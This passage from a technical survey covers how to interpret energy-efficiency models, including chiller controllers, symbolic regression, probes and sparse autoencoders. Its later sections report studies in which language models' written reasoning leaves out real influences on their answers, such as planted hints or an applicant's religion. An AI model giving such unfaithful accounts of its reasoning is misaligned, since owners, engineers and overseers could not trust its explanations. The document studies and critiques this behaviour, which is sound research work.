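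*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own method reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to Google's system. The label matters less to an operator than whether the software can show its predictions and the actions it rejected.

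Luo and colleagues' controller could show both. It used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings, in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 limits on actions.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and 24 other results with limits, such as temperatures.
3. It discarded combinations that might break those limits, with a margin for uncertainty.
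4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tried another to learn from the result.

If no action was safe, control returned to the plant's ordinary rules. During three-month trials, the new controller and the ordinary rules ran the plants on alternate days. The new controller cut energy use by about 9% at a university and 13% in a mixed-use building, and kept within the limits about as often as the ordinary rules.

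### Whether limits can replace an explanation

Limits have a practical advantage because software can enforce them every five minutes without human review. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) also favours explicit safety and plausibility checks over an opaque optimiser that operators would be reluctant to trust. Limits, a meter and a trial on alternate days can together show that a controller is reasonably safe and saves energy.

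A controller can always obey a limit on its own actions, such as a minimum setpoint for the chilled water, but it can keep a future temperature within limits only if its predictions and sensors are accurate. For example, if a thermometer reads 2 °C too high, a room at 19 °C appears to satisfy a 20 °C minimum.

Writing the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some of their limits were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too, and others conflicted, leaving no permitted action. The engineers found several unnecessary limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. When the ordinary controller took an action that the new one would have chosen if a limit had not prevented it, they worked with Trane to relax that limit. To do this, they had to know which limit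 was active and which action it had ruled out. Google's engineers therefore relied on explanations of a kind, although the 2018 list included none for operators.

Limits also do not prevent waste. A controller that cools an empty building to 22 °C all night may stay within every limit, and the meter will show only that energy use is high. To find the cause, an operator needs a record of the forecast, the active constraint and the best rejected plan at each step. A predictive controller has already calculated most of this, so saving it would take little extra effort. A policy that makes no forecast would need a separate simulation to produce the same record.

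## Extracting equations and internal features for research

Researchers looking for physical relationships want results that other people can write down, test and apply to cases nobody has measured. A neural network that predicts the heat loss of one test wall to within 2% is useful for that wall. A formula linking heat loss to wind speed might also work for a tower on the coast, and other researchers can try to prove it wrong.

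Researchers can search for a formula directly, or they can train a neural network and look inside it for the quantities it calculates.

### Searching for a formula

In ordinary regression, an analyst chooses the form of an equation and the software fits its coefficients. In symbolic regression, the software searches for the form as well. Suppose a researcher measures how much heat a wall's outer surface loses to the air at wind speeds of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second, and gets 14.4, 17.8, 22.6 and 25.7 watts per square metre per kelvin.

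Many programs begin with random formulas and improve them by a process modelled on evolution. They keep the formulas that fit best, swap parts between them and make small random changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. *Physics-consistent equation discovery for drug solubility in supercritical CO₂ through symbolic regression*, a study from outside energy, used 500 formulas in each of 100 generations, so the software tried about 50,000 candidates.

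A long enough formula can fit any set of measurements, including their errors. The search therefore adds a penalty for complexity, as *A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems* (2025) sets out:

score = error + λ × complexity

The lowest score wins, and λ determines how much extra error a simpler formula may have. One measure of complexity is the number of nodes, which counts every number, variable and operation. The formula 6 + 4v, where v is the wind speed, has five. With λ at 0.05, four candidates for the wall compare as follows:

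| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Score | Still air | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | 1 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 + 4v | 5 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 6 | 46 | 86 |
| 8.7 × v^0.68 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0 | 42 | 67 |
| Cubic through all four points | 13 | 0 | 0.65 | 24 | −93 | −2,240 |

The straight line has a slightly better score. If λ were 0.01, the cubic would have the better score, 0.13 against 0.21, even though it predicts that a strong wind heats the wall. Many programs therefore list the best formula at each level of complexity and let the researcher choose.

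The straight line and the power law differ by at most 2% within the measured range and have the same number of nodes, so neither the fit nor the penalty clearly separates them. At 20 metres per second, which is outside that range, the power law predicts 22% less heat loss than the straight line.

### Units and limiting cases

Researchers can rule out some candidate formulas by checking their units. A formula that adds a wind speed to a temperature is meaningless unless its constants convert the units. The constants 6 and 4 in the straight line carry units, but they apply only to air and this surface. Researchers often fit dimensionless numbers instead, to get a formula that works for other sizes and fluids. One example is the Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity.

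A limiting case is an extreme condition in which the answer is already known. A warm wall still loses heat in still air, because the air beside it warms up and rises. The power law predicts no loss, so it fails this check. But the straight line may be too steep at high speeds such as 20 metres per second, because heat transfer in turbulent flow along a flat surface grows roughly with v^0.8. The researcher would learn more from one measurement at 10 metres per second than from ten more at 3.

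*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) tests formulas on two sets of data, one inside the range used for fitting and one entirely outside it.

### Formulas for heat transfer and materials

A search can miss the right formula even when the right formula generated the data. *On the Existence of Logarithmic Terms in the Drag Coefficient* (2020) applied symbolic regression to data on heat transfer from a sphere, which came from an established equation called the Whitaker correlation. The search returned a different equation. At very low Reynolds numbers it reduces to

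Nu = a₁ + a₂ × √Pe

where Nu, the Nusselt number, is a dimensionless measure of heat transfer and Pe, the Péclet number, compares the heat carried by the flow with the heat conducted through the fluid. When the flow stops, Pe is zero and only a₁ remains. A sphere of radius R in a still fluid of conductivity k loses 4πkR watts per kelvin by conduction. Dividing by its surface area, 4πR², gives k / R. The Nusselt number is this figure times the diameter, divided by k, so a₁ should be 2.

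Pipe friction, which determines much of the pumping energy in a chilled-water system, has a similar problem. Johann Nikuradse measured it in the 1930s in pipes roughened with sand, and researchers still fit formulas to his data. *Order of Magnitude Analysis and Data-Based Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression* (2026) found one with 45 nodes that matched the training error of the best candidates, about 0.0123, but had a noticeably different structure. One of its terms is

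−0.0345 × tanh(32,950 / Re + 1.38)

where Re is the Reynolds number. The tanh is always between 0.88 and 1, so the term varies only from about −0.030 to −0.035. An engineer can calculate it but would struggle to say what physical process it represents. The training error also gives no measure of how well the formula would work for other pipes, and the researchers kept it as a contender pending further validation.

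*Bayesian machine scientist to compare data collapses for the Nikuradse dataset* (2020) also found several formulas that were almost equally plausible. It still found several after adding measurements from much smoother pipes at Princeton.

In *Missing physics discovery through fully differentiable finite element-based machine learning*, researchers extracted a formula for thermal conductivity from a neural network. They fitted candidate formulas to the network's output at 500 temperatures from 400 to 700 K, then discarded any that gave a negative or infinite conductivity between 1 and 1,500 K. This check removes impossible formulas, but a formula that gives twice the true conductivity at 250 K would still pass.

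Materials researchers often use a method called SISSO, which builds a long list of candidate terms from known properties of each material. Ten properties give 45 products and 90 ratios of two different properties. Combining those 135 terms and the original ten in the same way gives another 31,320, including duplicates. The software picks the term that most closely follows the target, then looks for a second term that accounts for the remaining errors. *Accelerating Materials-Space Exploration for Thermal Insulators by Mapping Materials Properties* (2022) used SISSO to find formulas for the heat that vibrations carry through a solid at 300 K. *Materials-Discovery Workflows Guided by Symbolic Regression* (2024) used it to look for oxides that remain stable in acid, for use in electrocatalysis.

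*Unveiling the Core of Materials Properties via SISSO and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that different combinations of properties can give equally accurate formulas. The properties in the selected formula therefore may not be the ones that govern the material. The paper proposes ranking properties by how strongly the predicted result responds to each.

More or better data may help researchers identify the right formula. According to *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), when the data are good enough to identify the true formula, any others that fit nearly as well resemble it, but close to the point where it can no longer be identified, very different formulas fit about equally well.

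*Data-driven HVAC Control Using Symbolic Regression* (2023) searched for a formula that predicts room temperature from earlier indoor and outdoor temperatures, power use and other readings. This method does not need detailed building information. However, if a thermostat kept the room temperature steady throughout the records, the formula may get the effect of heating wrong, as the models fitted to the Swiss apartment did.

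### Accurate orbits from the wrong laws

A network can predict almost perfectly without having learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force of gravity, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Symbolic regression produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not contain the distance, so doubling a planet's distance from its sun would leave the force unchanged instead of reducing it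 to a quarter. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law for every sample, so it was probably not the cause of the errors.

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network, using observed orbits in our solar system. But the researchers had built Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry into the method, and they say the result depended on these assumptions.

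### Attention weights

A forecasting network with an attention mechanism calculates a score s for each earlier reading and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1:

weight of reading i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

It then multiplies each weight by a value calculated from that reading and adds the results. Suppose a load forecast uses the load at the same hour yesterday, the same hour last week and one hour ago:

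| Reading | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 2 | 67% | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Last week | 1 | 24% | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| One hour ago | 0 | 9% | 1.0 | 0.09 |

A chart of the weights would suggest that the forecast depends mainly on yesterday, but yesterday contributes least to the sum.

In a network with several layers, the values also mix information from different inputs. To avoid this, *Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) applies attention to each input separately in forecasts for three US electricity markets. A weight on yesterday's temperature then concerns only temperature. A researcher still has to change the weight or the temperature reading to find out how much it affects the forecast.

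### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known quantity from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict condenser fouling from the internal activity of a chiller model, the chiller model contains information about fouling, though it may not use that information.

For example, suppose a network predicts a chiller's power from two internal numbers, the outdoor temperature T and the cooling load L in tons:

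power in kW = 0 × T + 0.76 × L

A probe can decode the outdoor temperature perfectly from a model's internal values even if the model doesn't use it to predict power. A researcher can check by changing the internal value for temperature and seeing whether the prediction changes. For example, a model might predict 380 kW at 35 °C and a load of 500 tons. If it doesn't use temperature, the prediction stays at 380 kW when the researcher changes the internal temperature value to 20 °C and keeps the load the same, but it could fall to 304 kW when the researcher changes the load to 400 tons.

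Vafa and colleagues add that when a probe can decode several descriptions of a situation, its results don't show which one the network uses. The result also depends on how the researcher describes the quantity. In networks trained on the board game Othello, probing for whether a piece was black or white gave different results from probing for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent.

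Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, intervened on Walrus, a large network that predicts how fluids and other physical systems develop. They averaged its internal activity over simulations with vortices and subtracted the average over simulations with smooth flow. Adding this difference to the activity during a prediction created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed vortices from a swirling one. In a fluid heated from below, adding a version of the difference averaged over all positions made convection start earlier and grow larger.

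This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the predictions changed in the expected direction. But strong interventions produced physically unrealistic velocities and pressures, and subtracting the difference sometimes inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it. Fear and colleagues do not know whether Walrus simulated a physically valid disturbance or only made the output look more like a vortex.

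*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) combined the two methods by adding directions found with probes to a video model's activations. This could shift the model's internal representation of physics either way, but the researchers had not yet turned the altered activations back into video.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only quantities that a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead separates a network's activity into many features without being told what they are. It converts the activity x, a list of numbers, into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x:

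reconstructed x = W × z + b

Training sets the values of W and b. Each entry of z is a feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the cases where it is active.

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Chronos, a large forecasting model. At each point studied, the autoencoders expanded 1,024 numbers into 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time. Removing a single feature increased the forecast error in all 392 tests on records from electricity transformers. The largest increases came from removing features in a middle layer, where many of the named features responded to sudden changes in level.

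The results do not fully support Mishra's conclusion that every tested feature matters to the forecasts. In the last encoder layer, removing one feature raised the error by 3.73 on average, yet removing up to 64 together reduced it from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that some features suit other kinds of data. Another possible explanation is that each test replaced the network's activity with an imperfect reconstruction and apparently compared the result with the original network. The reconstruction alone could then raise the error, whichever feature was removed. A larger test of 200 features in that layer fits this explanation, because the increases in error were almost identical (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). Mishra's procedure also left 82.8% of all features unnamed.

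In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) used a better comparison on another forecasting model, PatchTST, with the same family of transformer records. They measured each change against a reconstruction with all its features in place, and paired each selected feature with a control that was active about as often. Removing selected features that the model's variables share shifted the forecasts 2.04 to 2.40 times as much as removing the controls. For features specific to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others. Liu and Xie chose features that followed visible patterns, such as a steep slope, so these ratios do not describe a typical feature.

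Results in physics models are also mixed. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, altered a feature for tropical cyclones in the weather model GraphCast, and the predicted hurricanes changed in physically consistent ways. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, had less success with the physics model Walrus. They separated the activity of one middle layer into 22,528 features and searched for ones that tracked enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy in one simulation. But between 6% and 10% of the features passed the significance threshold, and patterns that were clear early in a simulation often disappeared later.

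The threshold may have been too easy to pass. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time, which removes any gradual trend. Two quantities that both change gradually during a simulation can be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. The researchers also did not intervene on the features, so the correlation of 0.85 does not show that Walrus uses the best-correlated feature.

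### A test for a chiller model

None of these experiments involved an energy-efficiency task. The transformer records come from the electricity industry, but forecasting them does not save energy or diagnose a fault. No published work seems to have examined the internals of savings baselines, fault detectors or retrofit models in the same way. Success with language models is weak evidence that this would work because, as Fear and colleagues point out, text already contains human concepts, while a network trained on physical measurements has to infer any concepts from the numbers.

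It would not be hard to test whether a chiller model uses a particular internal feature to recognise fouling. A researcher could take records from a clean chiller and a fouled one at the same load and outdoor temperature, and find a feature that is active only for the fouled chiller. The researcher would copy that feature's activity into the model's calculation for the clean chiller, then repeat the test with an unrelated feature that is active about as often. If the predicted probability of fouling rose from 5% to 60% with the first feature but only to 7% with the second, the model would probably be using the first to recognise fouling. The researcher would then need to repeat the test on other chillers and at other loads.

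## Written reasoning from language models

A sentence such as "seal the leaks first, because the house is old and draughty" is easier to read than a list of SHAP scores. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can write such sentences about any building. In some systems, the language model only describes the SHAP scores of another model that makes the prediction, so an engineer can compare the text with the scores. In others, the language model recommends the retrofit itself, and the engineer has only its written reasoning with which to judge the recommendation.

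### Putting SHAP scores into words

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* uses a language model to describe the scores that SHAP and LIME give to a neural network's inputs. The network predicts a building's energy use. A program then sends the language model a list containing the type of predictive model, its prediction, the highest-scoring inputs, the direction of each input's influence, and two measures of how reliable the scores are. A fixed prompt instructs the language model to write about five bullet points for non-technical readers, covering the main findings, the most important inputs, how the predictive model makes decisions, and any possible biases.

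Both reliability measures apply to the SHAP scores, not to the text. Fidelity, which was 0.998 for the energy model, measures how closely the scores add up to the network's predictions. Stability measures how much the scores change after a small change in the inputs:

stability = 1 − (average change in the scores) / (average size of the scores)

The energy model's stability was 0.719, so a small change in a building's data changed the scores by about 28%. The researchers do not report checking the generated text against the scores or asking readers what they understood, so their claim that the text makes the results understandable to everyone is untested.

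The prompt also makes mistakes more likely. It calls for analysis of a plot, but the program supplies a list of scores and no image. It also calls for comments on biases and decision-making, which the scores can only partly reveal, so the language model has to fill the gaps from general knowledge. GPT-3.5 did much the same when it explained an odd sunshine score in the Tucson office with a remark about renewable energy.

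Small changes in wording matter too. The neural network relied mainly on building type, while a random forest trained on the same data relied mainly on floor area. It would be correct to write that the network's predictions depend mainly on building type, but incorrect to write that energy use itself depends mainly on building type.

A simple program could catch some of these errors. If floor area has a score of +30 and building age has −5, the program can reject text that ranks age first or states that age raised the prediction. A fixed template ("Floor area raised the prediction by 30") would avoid such errors without a language model. If a language model writes the text, a person would still have to check it for added causes or advice.

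### Seven models and 400 homes

Shu and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?*, tested language models that recommend home energy retrofits. They took 400 homes in 49 US states from ResStock, an NREL dataset of 550,000 representative homes. The dataset has EnergyPlus results for each home under 16 retrofit packages, which combine heat pumps, air sealing, attic insulation and electric appliances. They added prices from another NREL database.

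Each home was described by 28 inputs that most households would know, such as its county, floor area, window type and thermostat settings. GPT-4o rewrote these inputs in everyday language. Each model was then prompted to act as a house retrofit specialist and choose the retrofit package with the greatest carbon dioxide (CO₂) reduction and the one with the shortest payback, which is the cost of the retrofit divided by the yearly saving on energy bills.

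Three of the five heat pumps differed only in efficiency, so Shu and Zhao merged them when scoring the answers. That left three kinds of heat pump, each with three levels of other work, plus one package without a heat pump, for ten options in all. The seven models were ChatGPT o1 and o3, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7.

| Share of homes in which the model's choice was | The best option | Among the best three | Among the best five |
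|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ reduction, average of seven models | 38.8% | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| CO₂ reduction, lowest to highest model | 25.5% to 54.5% | 53.8% to 86.3% | 68.5% to 92.8% |
| Payback, average of seven models | 11.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |
| Payback, lowest to highest model | 6.5% to 14.3% | 15.0% to 44.0% | 19.5% to 52.5% |
| Random choice from ten options | 10% | 30% | 50% |

For CO₂ reduction, the models did much better than random choice, but that is an easy standard. If one option were best in half of the homes, always recommending it would score 50%.

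For payback, the models found the best option about as often as random choice would, and one of the best five less often. This suggests that their choices were biased toward poor options. With 400 homes, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so even the highest score, 52.5% for Gemini 2.0, can't be distinguished from 50%.

A second opinion from another language model would not have helped much. The models agreed on an option less often than expected by chance. On payback, ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3 were right and wrong about the same homes, but their choices were among the best five in only 19.5% of homes, so two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

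### Cheap retrofits and long paybacks

Shu and Zhao identified one such mistake. When they asked for the retrofit with the shortest payback, most models chose the one with the lowest upfront cost and ignored the savings. Suppose insulation costs $3,000 and saves $150 a year, while a heat pump costs $8,000 and saves $800 a year:

insulation: 3,000 / 150 = 20 years

heat pump: 8,000 / 800 = 10 years.

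The shortcut selects the insulation, which takes twice as long to pay for itself.

Shu and Zhao then added a phrase telling the models to consider both the initial investment and the energy savings. The written reasoning began to include both, but the final recommendations often stayed the same. A reader would probably have found the new reasoning more convincing, even where the recommendation was no better.

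Only ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 gave detailed reasoning, and both followed the same five steps:

1. Assume how much energy the home uses now.
2. Reduce this by a percentage for insulation and air sealing.
3. Divide the remaining demand by the efficiency of the new heating or cooling system.
4. Assume how much energy new appliances would save.
5. Compare the packages.

An engineer might work in the same order. But for CO₂ reduction, ChatGPT o3's choice was among the best five options in 92.8% of homes, while DeepSeek R1's was among them in 68.5%, the lowest share of any model. Shu and Zhao attribute differences between the two models' recommendations to the values each model assumed.

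In the insulation example, one model might assume a heating bill of $1,000 a year and a 15% reduction, which gives a saving of $150 a year and a payback of 20 years. Another might assume a bill of $1,600 and a 25% reduction, which gives a saving of $400 a year and a payback of 7.5 years, making insulation the better choice. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The owner's bills would show which assumed bill is closer, but the percentage reduction needs separate evidence.

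### An influence missing from the reasoning

Shu and Zhao also report that an input called "usage level", which describes the occupants, influenced the models' choices but played no part in their reasoning. To measure influence, they trained a random forest to predict each model's choices from the 28 inputs and used the forest's importance scores, which add up to 100%. Usage level averaged about 2.5%.

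Usage level's score is weak evidence of influence because it is below 3.6%, the score each of the 28 inputs would have if all were equally important. A random forest also gives some importance to irrelevant inputs, because a few of its yes-or-no questions will match the data by chance. Inputs with many different values allow more questions, so the usual importance scores tend to favour them. County name was one of the highest-scoring inputs, and many counties probably had only one home among the 400. Its score may partly reflect both climate and this bias.

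The 2.5% score for usage level is also an average across the models, while the detailed reasoning came from only two. Shu and Zhao could have checked the score by adding a column of random numbers to the data. If that column had also scored about 2.5%, the score for usage level would not be evidence of influence.

A more direct approach would be to change only the usage level in a home's description and compare the recommendations. Answers can vary between runs of the same prompt, so each version needs many runs. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used this approach on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed or removed one piece of information in a question, collected 50 answers to each version and measured how far the answers shifted.

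Applied to a retrofit, the test might show that a model recommends a heat pump in 40% of runs when usage is low and 70% when it is high, and insulation in the rest. The measure of the shift, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is then

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) = 0.18.

It would be zero if the answers had not shifted. Matton and colleagues compare each input's effect with how often the explanations give it as a reason. Suppose the results for one home are:

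| Input | Effect on the answers | Explanations that give it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.30 | 100% |
| Floor area | 0.10 | 90% |
| Usage level | 0.18 | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.20, where 1 would mean that the explanations mention inputs in line with their effects. A single correlation from so few inputs is unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that combines data from many questions.

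On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of uncertainty. For one question, removing the patient's mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing anything else. Claude's explanations never gave mental state as a reason, but always cited the patient's vital signs, which had much less effect on its answers.

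Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used similar paired tests to search seven models for influences on their decisions that were missing from their written reasoning. In 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited it as a reason. For one pair of applications with identical finances, one response treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, while the other treated them as outweighed by good credit.

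A language model could call a ten-year payback attractive for one retrofit and too long for another. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so an owner who saw only one recommendation would not notice the inconsistency.

### Experiments with planted hints

Another kind of experiment plants an influence in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered once without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

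faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The main judge, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

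The result depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. In one of Young's two methods, Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other accepted certain keywords as acknowledgement and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the other method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
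| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by an automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young describes the ranking of the models as stable across both. An engineer should therefore not choose a model based on only one such ranking.

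Earlier tests of this kind, in 2025, included two of the models from the retrofit study. Young gives the acknowledgement rates in those tests as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 reached 74.8% in Young's own experiment, but this does not show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and judged the responses differently, and the model may have been updated.

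The professor's opinion is the hint most relevant to retrofit decisions. An owner might write, "Our contractor thinks we should get a heat pump," and receive five steps of reasoning that end by recommending a heat pump. To test whether the contractor's opinion influenced the answer, an engineer can remove that sentence or name a different retrofit, then run the question again several times.

The final answer reveals even less than the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Users of a retrofit tool that displays only the answer would usually miss such an influence.

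*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that a keyword search can wrongly suggest that the hint determined the answer, since a model might mention the hint only when checking an answer it reached by other means. The contractor's remark might lead a model to examine heat pumps first, but a genuine calculation might then determine the recommendation. Reasoning that omitted the remark would be incomplete, but the calculation would still be worth checking.

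### A model trained on retrofit simulations

The seven models in the retrofit study date from September 2024 to February 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small general language model, on simulated retrofits of about 536,000 US homes. An owner describes the house in ordinary language, and the model returns three options for cutting CO₂ and three for a short payback, with estimated savings and costs.

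The researchers tested the model on 2,000 homes kept out of training. Its three recommendations included the best of nine options for CO₂ reduction in 98.9% of homes and for payback in 93.3%. Without the extra training, the same model scored 79.3% and 49.8%. Three options chosen at random would include the best one 33% of the time.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 results, where each model made one choice and could score by naming the second- or third-best option. They also exclude answers that a program could not read, and the trained model produced more unreadable answers than the original did. The payback result may also be easier to achieve than it looks, because lighting and solar panels made up about two-thirds of the entries in the simulated lists of best payback options. A fixed list that included both might also score well.

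Shu and colleagues call the accompanying estimates calibrated, but they evaluated only the choice of options and whether a program could read the output. They do not report how accurate the estimated savings, costs or payback periods are. An owner with a limited budget might care about those numbers more than the ranking.

It is at least possible to check whether the numbers agree with each other. The researchers discount future savings by 3% a year, so the payback is the first year n in which

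S/1.03 + S/1.03² + … + S/1.03ⁿ ≥ cost

where S is the yearly saving. The $8,000 heat pump that saves $800 a year then takes 13 years to pay back instead of 10, and the $3,000 insulation takes 31 years instead of 20. If the tool listed the heat pump with these costs and savings but gave a payback of six years, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

The simulated answers also depend on assumptions about each retrofit. In the 2025 study, air sealing reduced leakage by 30%. The 2026 study used upper-bound performance for each option, so air sealing reduced the leakage area by 92%. If a home loses 4,000 kWh of heat a year through leakage and the loss falls in proportion, air sealing saves 1,200 kWh under the first assumption and 3,680 kWh under the second. A language model could reproduce the second figure exactly and still mislead an owner whose contractor reduces leakage by 30%.

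### Checking a recommendation without trusting the reasoning

An engineer in responsible charge of a retrofit can check the model's recommendation without determining whether its written reasoning is faithful. The engineer can first ask for a list of every value the model used and compare it with the survey, the bills and the contractor's quotation. Any value that appears in none of them is an assumption, and the engineer has to find evidence for it or replace it.

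Units need a separate check because a wrong unit can produce a believable price. Shu and Zhao's formula for the price of a ground-source heat pump is $870 plus $887 per kilowatt of capacity. A 3-ton heat pump has a capacity of about 10.5 kW, so it costs about $10,180. If the model puts 3 into the formula instead of 10.5, it gets $3,531, and the payback period appears to be about a third of its correct length.

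Some models write code for their calculations, as ChatGPT o3 did in part. Code is easier to check than prose because the engineer can run it. For example, code that calculates simple payback should return 20 years for a cost of $3,000 and an annual saving of $150, and 7.5 years if the annual saving is $400. The engineer should also confirm that the model recommends the option the code ranks first, since it may have written the recommendation without using the result.

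Finally, the engineer can simulate the existing home and each leading option separately, which takes four simulations for three options. The engineer should enter the contractor's quoted leakage reduction and prices, not the language model's values. If the simulations rank a different option first, the engineer can enter the language model's assumptions one at a time to see which one changes the ranking.

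## How explanations are tested

An explanation can misdescribe the model, or describe it correctly and still not help an engineer decide what to do. Researchers can check for misdescription by computer, for example by changing an input and seeing whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. To find out whether an explanation helps, they have to give it to people and record what those people decide.

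Computer tests usually come first, because developers can easily rerun them automatically whenever the software changes. In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) applied several of these tests to an electricity benchmark at the University of Bamberg. Like Energy Star, the benchmark compares a building's actual use with a prediction. The data covered 1,262 Irish homes. The models predicted yearly electricity use per square metre from 14 inputs, such as floor area, number of adults and whether the home heats its water with electricity.

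SHAP and LIME both explained the same XGBoost model. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) and the linear regression needed no separate explanation method, because the scores come directly from the EBM's curves and the regression's coefficients.

| | SHAP | LIME | EBM | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the model on test homes | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.613 | 0.535 |
| Faithfulness: fall in prediction without the input that raised it most | 7.27 | 6.88 | 7.91 | 5.32 |
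| Faithfulness: rise in prediction without the input that lowered it most | 6.37 | 5.54 | 5.06 | 6.20 |
| Stability | 0.697 | 0.634 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| Consistency | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 14.3% |
| Overall score | 0.930 | 0.418 | 0.749 | 0.220 |

The table seems to favour SHAP and the EBM, but some of its rows do not measure quite what their names suggest.

### Faithfulness: changing the inputs

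If the flow reading is the main reason for a chiller alarm, replacing it with a normal reading should change the model's output a lot. Suppose the predicted probability of a fault falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when a tester does this, but stays at 0.90 when the tester changes the chiller's age. An explanation that ranks flow first is then more faithful to the model than one that ranks age first.

Haag and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring input with its average over all the homes and defined faithfulness as

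average of [f(x) − f(x′)] / f(x)

where x is the home as recorded and x′ is the same home with the input replaced. They did this once for the input that raised the prediction most and once for the input that lowered it most. The formula gives a percentage change, but the paper does not state whether the published figures are percentages or kWh per square metre.

SHAP did slightly better than LIME, and the comparison is fair because both explain the same model. The comparison with linear regression is misleading because the measure reflects how strongly each model responds to its inputs as well as how well the scores describe the model. Suppose each extra resident adds 5 kWh per square metre to the regression's prediction, and a home has two more residents than average. The score for the number of residents is +10, and replacing that number with the average lowers the prediction by exactly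 10. The explanation is perfectly faithful, as it always is for a linear model. Yet linear regression has the smallest fall in the table, because its top inputs have smaller effects than those of the other models.

Changing one input at a time can also make an important input look irrelevant. Suppose a detector raises an alarm if either the condenser temperature or the condenser pressure is high, and both are high. Replacing either one leaves the alarm on, so neither appears to matter. A tester has to replace both together to see the effect. When inputs are correlated, replacing only one can create an impossible combination of readings, as it can in SHAP.

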